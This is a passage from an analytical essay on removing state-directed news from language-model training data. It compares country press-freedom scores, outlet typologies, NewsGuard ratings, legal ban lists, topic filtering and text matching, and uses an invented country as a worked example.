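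A press freedom score is also a flawed guide to newspapers because attacks on independent journalists lower it, as the arrests in Kestria did. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) counted 48 journalists in Russian prisons in April 2026.

A country's score can still be useful to someone who knows nothing else about an article, since a news article from North Korea is far more likely to come from the state than one from Norway. But a curation team also knows which website published the article, so it could check a guess based on the country's score. The score's value depends on how often such guesses are wrong.

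### Independent outlets from low-scoring countries

*Novaya Gazeta*, one of Russia's best-known independent newspapers, still worked from Moscow until November 2026, in a country that RSF ranks 172nd of 180 for press freedom. Meduza's *Novaya Gazeta closes after 33 years under state pressure* (2026) describes how the staff took down portraits of six murdered colleagues and left their office of 29 years. The newspaper blamed officials and the security services for the closure, while the Kremlin called it ordinary turnover among media outlets.

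A filter that excluded Russia would treat *Novaya Gazeta* the same way as RT, the state broadcaster. The paper's closure makes such a filter more accurate, because a larger share of new Russian news pages will come from the state. A filter that excluded Eritrea, where RSF found no independent outlets left, would make almost no mistakes.

Many other independent Russian journalists have left the country. JX Fund's *Russia* (2025), a country profile from an organisation that supports exiled journalists, counts at least 63 active independent Russian media projects that have moved to more than 25 countries. Another JX Fund report (2025) estimates that exiled Russian media reach about 9% of adults inside Russia, and some of these outlets still have correspondents there.

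Russia has the largest community of exiled journalists, but many other low-scoring countries have them too. JX Fund's *Panorama of Independent Exiled Media Amid Global Geopolitical Turbulence in 2026* (2026) also covers Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Iran, Myanmar, Nicaragua and Syria. Cuba, which RSF ranks 160th, has El Toque, an independent outlet that has worked from exile since 2019, according to the Reuters Institute's *As grant funding dries up, exiled newsrooms are finding hope*. A developer who wanted reliable text about these countries would probably start with outlets like these.

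### State-directed outlets in high-scoring countries

South Africa ranks 21st in RSF's 2026 index, higher than any other African country and four places above France. Its score of 77.95 would pass almost any cut-off. But State Media Monitor, a database of government-run media, classifies the country's public broadcaster, the SABC, as "captured". WorldStateMedia, a dataset that builds on that database, classifies the SABC as "controlled".

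The two assessments are compatible. RSF's score reflects South Africa's strong constitution and its competitive private newspapers. The broadcaster's label reflects its governance and exposure to political influence, as State Media Monitor's *South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC)* (2026) explains. In late 2022, for example, President Cyril Ramaphosa delayed appointing a new board by more than six months.

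"Controlled" is nevertheless a harsh word for the SABC, which State Media Monitor itself calls partially independent. A South African watchdog judged the broadcaster's coverage of the 2024 election significantly more balanced than before, with fairly equal airtime for opposition parties. But SABC journalists told interviewers in 2025 that colleagues still censor themselves on subjects such as national security and disputes within the African National Congress, the largest governing party.

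Private ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. State Media Monitor's *South Africa* (2026) also classifies Independent Media as captured. This commercial group publishes the *Cape Times*, *The Star* and the news site IOL. When the group changed hands in 2013, a state-owned South African investor took 25% and two investors linked to the Chinese state together took 20%. The profile reports patterns consistent with those ties in the group's editorial line and its use of syndicated stories.

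Namibia ranks 23rd, yet its broadcaster, news agency and state publishing company are all under state control, according to State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Southern Africa* (2026). The article covers ten outlets in Namibia, South Africa, Botswana and Lesotho, and classifies none as independent. Journalists' freedom in Namibia comes largely from the private press and the wider legal environment, which a country score measures much better than it measures the government's newsrooms.

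Foreign propaganda can also appear on websites that no state owns. The Reuters Institute's profile of South Africa's media cites an OpenAI report on a ChatGPT user who generated at least 38 pro-Kremlin articles. Most appeared on South African news sites under the name of a writer who doesn't exist. State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Sub-Saharan Africa in 2025* records a growing number of African outlets that take support from Chinese state-controlled media or sign cooperation agreements with them. A filter based on South Africa's or Namibia's score would keep all these pages.

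### Which country a website belongs to

So far each outlet has had an obvious country, but a web address doesn't always reveal one, as with Meduza. According to dekoder's *Meduza*, a profile on a German site that translates Russian journalism, Galina Timchenko founded the outlet in 2014 after losing her job as editor of the Russian news site Lenta.ru. Her whole team left with her and set up the new site in Riga, Latvia. Russia has blocked it since March 2022.

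A curation team could assign Meduza to a country in several ways, with different results.

| Method | Country | Result if the team excludes Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ending of the address (.io) | British Indian Ocean Territory | No RSF score |
| Headquarters | Latvia | Kept |
| Main audience | Russia | Excluded |
| Origin of the newsroom | Russia | Excluded |

People who study exiled media have good reasons to assign an outlet to the country of its audience. A Reuters Institute fellowship paper (2025) uses only this criterion, regardless of where an outlet is registered or who funds it. That is sensible for research on Russian journalism, but a filter using the same rule would put Meduza on the same list as RT. Assigning outlets by headquarters would work better for a filter, although an exiled newsroom in Georgia, which RSF now ranks 135th, could still fall below the cut-off.

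The simplest method, assigning a website to a country by the ending of its address, would fail badly for the text that worries developers most. Li and colleagues, who built WorldStateMedia, examined 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state media. Fewer than 40 came from addresses that did not end in .com. The largest sources were rt.com, tass.com and sputniknews.com. A filter that removed every .ru address would therefore miss almost all of Russia's English-language state media, and it would remove independent Russian sites that had kept .ru.

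### A worked example

How much these mistakes matter depends on how many pages they affect. In an invented example, a collection contains 1,000,000 news pages, of which 300,000 come from countries that score below a cut-off of 50. The state directs 60% of those 300,000 pages and 5% of the rest.

| | State-directed | Independent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off (removed) | 180,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 |
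| Above the cut-off (kept) | 35,000 | 665,000 | 700,000 |
| Total | 215,000 | 785,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter wrongly removes 120,000 pages and misses 35,000 state-directed ones. Its precision, the share of removed pages that are state-directed, is 180,000 out of 300,000, or 60%. Its recall, the share of all state-directed pages that it removes, is 180,000 out of 215,000, or 84%.

Under this rule, precision is the share of pages from the excluded countries that are state-directed. No index publishes that share, so a team would have to read a sample of pages or classify the outlets to know its filter's precision.

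The overall figures also don't show how the filter's mistakes are distributed across countries. The filter removes about 15% of all independent pages, including every independent page from the countries below the cut-off. Those pages may be the only local reporting about those countries that their governments did not approve.

Precision also depends on how the team assigns outlets to countries. Suppose 40,000 of the wrongly removed pages come from exiled outlets headquartered in high-scoring countries. If the team assigned them by headquarters instead of audience, it would keep those pages, and precision would rise to 69% with no loss of recall.

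To see what happens at other cut-offs, the same million pages can be split into four groups of countries:

- Below 30 points: 100,000 pages, 90% of them state-directed.
- From 30 to 50: 200,000 pages, 45% state-directed.
- From 50 to 70: 300,000 pages, 10% state-directed.
- Above 70: 400,000 pages, 1.25% state-directed.

| Cut-off | Pages removed | Wrongly removed | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
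| 30 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 125,000 | 90% | 42% |
| 50 | 300,000 | 120,000 | 35,000 | 60% | 84% |
| 70 | 600,000 | 390,000 | 5,000 | 35% | 98% |

A cut-off of 30 wrongly removes few pages but misses more than half of the state-directed text. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 70 removes another 30,000 state-directed pages, but it also removes 270,000 independent ones, or nine for every state-directed page. A team that cared only about propaganda might accept that ratio, but one that also wanted its model to learn about the world probably wouldn't.

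A better index would help less than one might expect. Robinson gives a formula that connects the correlation between groups with the correlation between individuals. It has a term for differences within each group, but here that term is zero because every page from a country gets the same score. What remains is

r = η × rₑ

Here rₑ is the correlation, across countries, between a country's score and its share of state-directed pages, and r is the correlation, across individual pages, between the country's score and whether the page is state-directed. The factor η is the square root of the proportion of the variation among pages that comes from differences between countries.

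In the example, about 46% of the variation lies between the four groups, so η is 0.68. Even if an index tracked each group's share of state-directed pages perfectly, so that rₑ was 1 (or −1, if high scores mean freedom), its correlation with individual pages couldn't be stronger than 0.68. More coders, better vignettes or a fairer definition of democracy could improve rₑ but wouldn't change η. Only information about the outlets or the articles themselves can separate the *Courier* from Kestria's government daily.

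### Cut-offs that move

The example assumes fixed scores, but real scores change. Reporters Without Borders put 13.7% of countries in its two lowest categories, "difficult" and "very serious", in 2002, and 52.2% in 2026. The share was still under a third in 2013, according to DW. A rule excluding countries rated "difficult" or worse would have excluded about one country in seven in 2002 and would exclude more than half now.

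Some of that increase may come from RSF's change of method in 2022. A filter removes a newspaper from the training data whether its country's score fell because of a new questionnaire or because of a coup.

Countries can cross a cutoff quickly. Uganda, Ethiopia and Rwanda all moved into the lowest category in RSF's 2025 index. Ecuador fell from 94th to 125th in the 2026 index after the murders of two journalists.

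Hong Kong shows how such changes affect old web pages. Global Voices' *Hong Kong's press freedom plunged from satisfactory to a 'difficult situation'* (2022) reports that Hong Kong fell from 18th place in 2002 to 80th in 2021, then to 148th in 2022 after police pressure forced two major independent outlets, *Apple Daily* and *Stand News*, to close. It now ranks 140th. *Apple Daily*'s founder, Jimmy Lai, recently received a 20-year prison sentence. If a team applied Hong Kong's current category to snapshots going back to 2013, it would exclude any *Apple Daily* pages in them, partly because the authorities had shut the paper down.

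The reverse can happen after a dictatorship falls. Syria rose from 177th to 141st in the 2026 index, so a team that excluded the 30 lowest-ranked countries would now readmit Syrian text, including old articles from Bashar al-Assad's state news agency. The text would stay out if the team instead excluded countries in RSF's lowest category, "very serious", where GIJN notes that Syria remains.

Judging each page by its country's score for the year it appeared would allow *Apple Daily*'s older articles to be included while still excluding Assad's agency. But pages often lack a reliable date, and RSF's scores from before and after 2022 are hard to compare. This method would also still exclude an outlet like *Novaya Gazeta*, which stayed independent after its country's score had fallen sharply.

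### State media in the web archive

WorldStateMedia (October 2026) searched existing training data for the state and public media of 136 countries and found 118 million articles in 114 languages, 79 million of them in English. It started with State Media Monitor's list of named outlets and then looked for each outlet's web address, so it didn't have to guess a country from an address.

They first gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, each company's name, country and list of channels and newspapers, and a few worked examples, and asked it to fill in the website addresses. Then they checked every address by hand and searched for a replacement if one was wrong. This produced a table of 640 outlets with 1,183 different addresses in 173 countries. They extracted every page on those sites from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, and kept countries with more than 10,000 pages and languages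 with more than 100,000 pages from any source.

State Media Monitor uses seven labels, which Li and colleagues merge into two. "Controlled" covers outlets that State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025) describes as fully under state authority, as well as public and private outlets whose coverage the authorities shape through governance or money. "Independent" covers the rest, such as the BBC. The table shows each country's press freedom rank and the share of its English pages that are from controlled outlets.

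| Country | RSF rank, 2026 | English state and public media pages | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 2,091 | 0% |
| Czech Republic | 11 | 238,000 | 95.5% |
| South Africa | 21 | 3.75 million | 100% |
| Namibia | 23 | 166,000 | 100% |
| France | 25 | 1.36 million | 0% |
| United States | 64 | 15.7 million | 58.3% |
| Singapore | 123 | 4.61 million | 100% |
| Turkey | 163 | 2.3 million | 100% |
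| Russia | 172 | 8.26 million | 100% |
| China | 178 | 2.35 million | 100% |

For countries near the bottom of RSF's ranking, the country is a good guide to whether its state media are controlled, but it is a poor guide for countries near the top. In the Czech Republic, the share of state and public media pages that come from controlled outlets even differs by language, and is only 5.3% in languages other than English.

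These figures limit the recall of a country filter. Across all countries, controlled outlets account for roughly 46 million English pages. About 13 million come from the United States and South Africa, neither of which is in RSF's two lowest categories. A filter that excluded every country in those categories would therefore miss at least 28% of the controlled pages.

The American figure depends on the agency that runs Voice of America, which State Media Monitor counted as independent until 2025. Without the American pages, South Africa alone still accounts for about 10% of what remains. "Controlled" also doesn't mean that every page is propaganda. The sample article that Li and colleagues print from IOL, for example, is about an album by the singer Davido.

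The data can't show the filter's precision, because they contain no private newspapers apart from a few captured ones. Measuring precision would require also counting the independent pages from low-scoring countries. Countries such as India, whose state media work mainly through radio and television, are also missing or underrepresented.

### Why controlled pages now dominate

WorldStateMedia reports that controlled outlets' share of state and public media pages in the English snapshots rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues describe two jumps, one in 2016 and one from late 2024, with different causes.

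In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages stayed about the same. The controlled share rose from 36% to 60% between two consecutive snapshots about a month apart. Governments could not have transformed their publishing that quickly, so a change in what the crawler collected seems the more likely cause.

The second jump happened mainly because independent publishers blocked web crawlers from their sites. The number of pages from these publishers fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. This seems to have begun somewhat before late 2024, since the controlled share was already about 80% in a snapshot from around the end of May that year.

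Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so outlets that changed category can't have caused the rise in their series. But the figures depend on the year of the labels. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82% instead.

The 93% mostly reflects the disappearance of independent broadcasters such as the BBC from the web archive, rather than a surge in state propaganda. State and public media fell from 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the shares above puts controlled pages at about 0.14% of the archive in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, a modest increase, while independent public media fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. A filter cannot correct that loss because it only removes text.

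### Small languages

State media make up a tiny part of the huge English archive but a substantial part of the small archives in some other languages. The last column of the table is the product of the first two and estimates the controlled share of all pages in each language.

| Language | State and public media, share of all pages | Controlled, share of those | Controlled, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
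| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% | 3.1% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.1% |

The estimates for Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian are probably too low, because many of the outlets' pages in those languages have no label. Russia and China publish a lot of state media, but it makes up a small share of the Russian and Chinese text because there is so much other text in those languages. The collection has only 166,000 Uyghur pages, so a handful of websites can supply a tenth of them.

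The merged label can also group opponents together, such as China's state press and Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster that has published in Uyghur and reported on China's repression of the Uyghurs. A team that removed every Uyghur page labeled as controlled could lose both. Filtering by country would remove the Chinese pages and keep the American ones, which in this case is probably closer to what the team wanted.

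A page's language is a poor guide to its country, as Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger, shows. State and public media supply 7% of Hausa pages, almost all from independent outlets. But all of Nigeria's state outlets in the data are controlled, and they have only 323 pages in languages other than English, so most of these roughly 40,000 pages probably come from the foreign-language services of broadcasters such as the BBC. A filter by country would treat those pages as British or German and keep them, but whether it kept a privately owned Hausa newspaper in Nigeria would depend on Nigeria's score.

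## Labelling outlets and texts instead of countries

Researchers, companies and regulators already label outlets and texts for other purposes. A developer who wanted to keep the *Kestria Courier* and exclude Kestria's government daily could borrow their methods.

| Method | What goes in | Who judges | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet typology | Budgets, ownership, appointments, interviews | Media researchers | One of seven levels of state control |
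| Commercial rating | A website's articles and policies | Journalists at a rating company | A score out of 100 |
| Platform label | Ownership, funding, editorial rules | A social media company | A tag on an account |
| Legal list | Complaints, monitoring, government reports | Governments and regulators | A list of banned outlets or addresses |
| Topic filter | The words in each document | Software, then the developer | Groups of documents to drop |
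| Text matching | A collection of known state texts | Whoever assembles the collection | The share of a page that copies them |
| Model judgement | A question or an article | A language model | A score or label |

### Seven levels of state control

State Media Monitor, the database behind the outlet labels in the previous section, covers companies that run state and public media, along with some private companies that serve a government. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* describes three tests:

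- Funding: does direct state support make up at least half of the annual budget?
- Ownership and governance: does the government own most of the company, or appoint most of its board on political grounds?
- Editorial control: does the state prevent journalists from making their own editorial decisions?

The answers place a company at one of seven levels, which Dragomir and Jasin (2025), in *Independence Under Siege*, define roughly as follows.

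| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| State-controlled | Fully subordinate to the state |
| Captured public | The state owns or manages the outlet and uses this to shape coverage |
| Captured private | Privately owned, but dependent on government contracts or advertising that compromise its coverage |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | The state pays and manages but doesn't interfere in coverage |
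| Independent, state-funded | The state pays, but governance and coverage are independent |
| Independent, state-managed | The state owns or governs the outlet, but most of its money comes from elsewhere and its journalists are generally free |
| Independent public | Both funding and governance protect the outlet from the government |

In 2025, 392 of the 606 outlets were at the lowest level and 19 were at the highest. The proportions hardly changed in the November 2026 edition. State Media Monitor's *Global Study* counts 493 of 588 outlets, or 83.8%, as controlled or captured.

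The four independent levels differ in who pays and who manages, but at all four the journalists decide what to publish. A curation team that reduces the seven levels to "controlled" and "independent" therefore relies on the third test, which State Media Monitor calls the hardest to assess. Some cases are easy because a law openly makes the outlet an organ of propaganda. For the rest, researchers use press coverage, reports by campaign groups and interviews with local experts. In selected countries they also examine a sample of news items from a tense period, such as an election.

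The evidence for a single outlet is often thin. Dragomir and Jasin's team conducted 363 interviews for 170 countries, about two per country and fewer than one per outlet, whereas V-Dem puts each question to about five coders. Dragomir and Jasin don't report whether two researchers classifying the same outlet independently would choose the same level. But State Media Monitor publishes its reasons in profiles, so an editor can dispute them.

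The database would be little help with the *Courier*, because it includes a private outlet only if there is evidence of persistent control by people linked to the state. Such control is hard to document because it develops slowly and through intermediaries. In Hungary, for example, the government reportedly controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation that it did not officially own. A team that treated every unlisted newspaper as independent would miss any state-controlled ones that researchers had not yet investigated.

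A filter also needs web addresses. The 2024 edition covered nearly 7,000 channels, newspapers and other titles but not the websites of traditional media, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Government-controlled media dominates around the world, says new report* (2024). A team would have to find those addresses itself, as Li and colleagues did for WorldStateMedia.

### Old articles under new labels

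In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from "independent, state-funded and state-managed" to the lowest level, state-controlled.

State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)*, as updated in October 2026, gives the reasons. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to shrink to the minimum the law required. In January 2026 the American radio network NPR reported that an agency executive had urged Voice of America's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump. Four Voice of America journalists then sued, alleging that managers had suppressed coverage and made them publish White House talking points almost word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

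All this is relevant to what Voice of America publishes now, but not to an article it published in 2016. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, a limitation they acknowledge. As a result, about 9.2 million American pages in their English data count as controlled, though none of them would under the 2024 labels.

Very few of those pages can date from the period of state control. The English data end in mid-2025, a few months after Trump's order, which silenced much of the agency. Voice of America worked in 49 languages before March 2025, but by October 2026 it was broadcasting in only eight, not including English. A filter that used today's label would remove more than a decade of journalism because the government later took control of the newsroom.

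Li and colleagues' table of websites also gives the agency's label to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, which it was not meant to cover. State Media Monitor applies the label only to the agency's federal broadcasters, Voice of America and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting. The other two are separate non-profit companies that receive grants from the agency, and according to the profile they need their own assessments. Giving them their funder's label repeats, on a smaller scale, the problem of giving a newspaper its country's score.

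The label itself also relies partly on country scores. State Media Monitor's earlier profile, published in June 2026, relied mainly on the attempted shutdown, frozen funding and political appointments, while the October version puts more weight on interference in coverage. Both cite the United States' fall in RSF's index as further support, so a team that combined State Media Monitor's labels with RSF's index would count some of the same evidence twice.

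The American relabelling excludes articles that should stay in, but relabelling can also keep articles that a team wanted to exclude. After a change of government in Poland, State Media Monitor upgraded the country's public television and radio to independent in 2025, following what Dragomir and Jasin describe as years of political capture. A team that applied the new label to an article from 2019 would treat captured television as independent.

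A team could avoid both errors by using the label for the year an article appeared. But the seven-level system dates only from 2021, so someone would have to classify the outlets for earlier years. They would also have to settle old arguments about the American agency's independence. Critics often questioned it before 2025, partly because the agency's broadcasters had to carry government-mandated editorials, as Victoria University of Wellington's *Trump silences the Voice of America* (2025) notes. A single label for Voice of America would cover both those editorials and its news.

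### NewsGuard's scores

NewsGuard is an American company that rates the reliability of news websites and sells its ratings to advertisers and technology companies. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, and a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
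| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

A NewsGuard journalist reviews the site and contacts the site for comment if it may fail a criterion. At least one senior editor and the company's two chief executives then check the result. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60.

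In June 2026 the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, complained about the results. Its article *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* reports that China's state-owned *China Daily* scored 44.5, while the conservative American outlet Newsmax scored 20. China's state broadcaster CGTN also scored 44.5, compared with 22.5 for One America News Network and 17.5 for *The Federalist*. Brendan Carr, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, had made a similar complaint in a 2024 letter to technology companies.

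Almost the entire gap between the NewsGuard scores of *China Daily* and Newsmax comes from the 22-point test on false content, which *China Daily* passed and Newsmax failed. On the other eight criteria, worth 78 points in total, *China Daily* scored 22.5 and Newsmax 20. The two might be much closer if NewsGuard gave partial credit for accuracy, but NewsGuard considers this impractical for people who rate thousands of sites.

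NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, accused the *Free Beacon* of cherry-picking. He pointed out that Fox News and the *New York Post* are also conservative and that both score well above *China Daily*. He said Newsmax had published enough false or misleading claims to fail the first criterion, but that *China Daily* had not.

NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. Skibinski conceded that China's control of information might leave some false claims impossible to disprove, but he thought requiring evidence was still better than guessing. Gene Hamilton, the president of America First Legal, a conservative legal group, argued that NewsGuard should not rate Chinese state outlets at all.

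Skibinski's rule is sensible for a company that has to defend its ratings, but it allows a government to improve its newspapers' scores by suppressing the evidence against them. The criteria allow NewsGuard to fail a government-owned outlet that quotes its owner's falsehoods without challenge, yet *China Daily* passed. An independent newspaper that hides its reporters' names for their safety loses five points, which NewsGuard admits is a weakness. The *Courier*'s score would therefore fall if it stopped printing bylines after the two arrests.

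The *Free Beacon* also suspects political bias. It found that 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers had donated to Democrats between 2015 and 2022 and six to Republicans, and it cites studies in which left-leaning outlets score higher on average. Donations don't show how people rate websites, and the difference in average scores could reflect a real difference in accuracy. Fox News also goes against the pattern, scoring 20 points higher than its left-leaning rival MSNBC. The *Free Beacon* has an interest in the dispute because NewsGuard rates it, at 80. During its reporting, it persuaded NewsGuard to withdraw the only example of a supposed falsehood from the *Free Beacon*'s entry.

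No AI company has confirmed using the disputed American scores in training. NewsGuard began offering its ratings for that purpose in 2023, but Skibinski says AI companies have used only a product that covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Anthropic and Microsoft told the *Free Beacon* that they don't train on NewsGuard's data.

Even if every rating were fair, the scores would not reliably identify state propaganda. They measure whether a site misleads its readers, and a state can direct a newspaper that rarely prints a provable falsehood. A team that removed every site scoring below 40 would exclude Newsmax and keep *China Daily*. That result might be defensible if the team were filtering for accuracy, but not if it were filtering out state propaganda.

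### Labels on social media

Facebook began labelling state-controlled media in June 2020. It defined them as outlets wholly or partly under a government's editorial control. Its staff considered press freedom in the outlet's country alongside the outlet's own mission, ownership, funding, leadership, editorial guidelines and accountability. Government funding alone was not enough for an outlet to be labelled. An outlet could appeal by showing, for example, that a law protected its independence.

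Researchers often make the same distinction. Media Manipulation Casebook's *State-controlled media* applies the term only to outlets that have lost their editorial freedom to government influence, pressure or money, which excludes the BBC and Canada's CBC.

Twitter used a similar definition until April 2023. Its policy named NPR and the BBC as examples of publicly funded outlets that were not "state-affiliated". A few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it gave NPR that label, which it also used for RT and China's Xinhua news agency. NPR replied that less than 1% of its budget came directly from the federal government. Within days Twitter changed the label to "government-funded" and gave it to the BBC as well, then changed the BBC's to "publicly funded". NPR stopped posting. Later that month Twitter removed all such labels, including those on RT and Xinhua.

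A developer who copied Twitter's labels in the first week of April would have treated NPR like RT. By the end of the month, neither outlet had a label, though NPR's funding and editorial independence had not changed.

### Lists with legal force

Government bans seem to spare a developer from having to judge outlets itself. EU sanctions cover over 1,000 Russian organisations and people, including media and what the European Commission calls propaganda actors, according to Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024). National regulators add their own lists. Latvia's broadcasting regulator had blocked 414 websites by August 2025, according to Taradiuk's *Latvia blocks 10 websites spreading Russian propaganda* (2025). The regulator finds these sites through complaints from residents, reports from the government and its own monitoring.

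The Latvian company Tilde used such lists for its multilingual model TildeOpen. Its researchers removed pages from banned domains in every language. They also used public and custom blacklists of sites known for disinformation or fabricated news.

The bans did not cover all pro-Russian media. Bergmanis writes in *The LLM data dilemma* that the Latvian list made exclusion easy, but that pro-Russian media in Serbian were a bigger problem. None of those sites was banned in the EU, though many published hearsay with fake photographs. One ran a headline saying that NATO convoys had flooded Polish roads.

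Propagandists can also move to new websites. The Pravda network, a group of over 190 pro-Kremlin websites that the French government exposed in 2024, published more than 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to get them into training data. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) reports that the network became prominent after the EU sanctioned RT and Sputnik. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl contains pages from the network, so a developer who blocked only the original Russian outlets would still collect some of this material.

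Bergmanis and colleagues say complying with the bans was a legal obligation and not "a research decision or an editorial choice". They cite two EU regulations from 2022. The first, Regulation 2022/350, forbids operators to broadcast the listed outlets' content or to help others broadcast it, by means such as cable, satellite, internet providers and video-sharing platforms. It doesn't mention copying text into a private collection or training a model on it. Its preamble leaves the outlets free to do other work in the EU, such as research and interviews. Bergmanis and colleagues also cite in support a court case that RT France brought against the ban on its broadcasts.

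A lawyer could still argue for a broader reading. The European Commission told Google in 2022 that the ban required it to remove RT and Sputnik from search results. If a model repeated RT's articles to users, its developer might be helping to distribute them. But Bergmanis and colleagues' own test suggests that TildeOpen would rarely repeat them. They gave the model the first half of 965 training documents and compared its continuations with the real second halves. Only 51 continuations were notably similar, and most of those were translations or computer code.

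The rest of the legal argument is weaker. Bergmanis and colleagues describe the Latvian regulator's decisions as binding across the EU, but a national order to block a website normally applies only in that country. They also count the Pravda network among the sanctioned domains, but both regulations date from two years before the French government exposed the network, so any duty to exclude it would have to come from another law. No law obliged Tilde to compile custom blacklists. A European company had good reason to be cautious about RT, but the regulation does not clearly require anyone to remove RT's articles from training data.

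### Two hundred topics

After removing the blacklisted domains, Tilde's researchers still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. They sorted this text into 200 clusters with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by words that tend to occur together. They then dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters.

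This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The final collection has 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, so if the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens. That is two-fifths as much text as Tilde had in Latvian.

A cluster of words shows what a document is about but not which side it takes. A Meduza report on civilians killed in Ukraine would share many words with a Russian ministry's denial, so the filter would probably remove both. It could also remove a memoir of Stalin's camps or advice for gay teenagers.

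Tilde's press release says the company used topic modelling to block sensitive material from Kremlin-controlled sources. According to the paper, the topic filter was broader and removed whole clusters, whatever the source. It ran after the blacklists had already taken out the best-known Kremlin outlets, so much of what it removed must have come from websites that were not on any list.

Nobody knows how much of the removed text was propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues don't report checking a sample of it. They lacked the resources to train a second model without the filter for comparison, and they ran no tests for political bias. They accept that they may have lost some social and cultural nuance, for example from discussion forums.

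They justify this step by pointing to Russian censorship, and don't claim that the law required it. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has carried a sentence of up to 15 years in prison. A law passed that December also made it illegal to express almost any favourable view of LGBT people. They argue that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so on these subjects it mostly contains the one view that people can safely express. A model trained on it would present the result of legal pressure as public opinion.

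That is a judgement about a country, though a more careful one than a press freedom score. It is based on particular laws and excludes only articles on the subjects they affect, so a Russian article about football or chemistry stays in. In Kestria, if reporting on ministers' property deals were a crime, such a filter would remove articles about them and keep the rest of the *Courier*.

The filter still treats every document as typical of its country. Exiled journalists and many Ukrainians also write in Russian, beyond the reach of Russian courts. The laws date from 2022, while one of Tilde's sources, the multilingual FineWeb, goes back to 2013. A 2015 article opposing the fighting in eastern Ukraine was legal when published, but the filter would probably have removed it.

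Bergmanis and colleagues also apply the argument only to Russian. They write that text in their other languages comes from places where people can express a plurality of views on these subjects. But those languages include Turkish and Hungarian. RSF ranks Turkey 163rd for press freedom, and controlled state media make up a larger share of Turkish pages than of Russian ones in Li and colleagues' data. Hungary has restricted minors' access to portrayals of homosexuality since 2021. If legal pressure justifies a topic filter for Russian, Tilde should at least have examined Turkish and Hungarian too.

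The censorship argument also counts against removing whole topics. If Russian law has made critical writing about the war scarce, the critical articles that remain are especially valuable, and the filter removes them too. Tilde could have combined its two methods by removing war coverage except from a list of independent exiled outlets. Compiling that list would have taken far less work than reading the documents.

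### Matching copied text

A list of web addresses can't separate a website's own journalism from text it republishes from foreign state media. Dragomir and Jasin give examples from Asia. *The Jakarta Post*, an Indonesian newspaper, circulates content from *China Daily*. Cambodia's Fresh News regularly republishes Xinhua and CGTN in English and Khmer, and 12 Thai outlets joined a news-sharing agreement with Xinhua in 2019. A filter by address has to keep or remove all of *The Jakarta Post*, and a filter by country has to keep or remove every Indonesian source.

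Text matching compares each page with a collection of known state texts and looks for shared runs of words. *State media control influences large language models*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, summarises a study that used this method to trace scripted Chinese news in training data. A developer would need little new software, because pipelines already compare runs of words to find duplicates.

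Suppose Kestria's government daily publishes a 400-word editorial, which contains 396 overlapping runs of five words. A website abroad reprints it with one word in ten changed at random. Each run has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of surviving intact, so a filter that flags pages sharing more than half of their runs with the editorial would catch the copy. If the website changed one word in five, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the runs would survive, and the filter would miss the copy. A translation would share almost no runs with the original, so the team would need to collect the state's texts in each language.

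The same threshold protects journalists who quote the government. If the *Courier* quoted 100 words of the editorial in an 800-word article criticising it, only 96 of the article's 796 runs would match, or 12%. Of the methods in the table, only this one could remove the editorial from a foreign website while keeping the *Courier*'s reply.

Someone still has to decide which texts belong in the collection. When two newspapers print the same article, a ministry may have sent it to both, or both may have bought it from a private news agency. Xinhua also publishes football results and earthquake reports, and text matching would find copies of those as easily as copies of a speech. Matching also misses original articles that a state commissions, since there is no earlier text to compare them with.

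### Asking a language model

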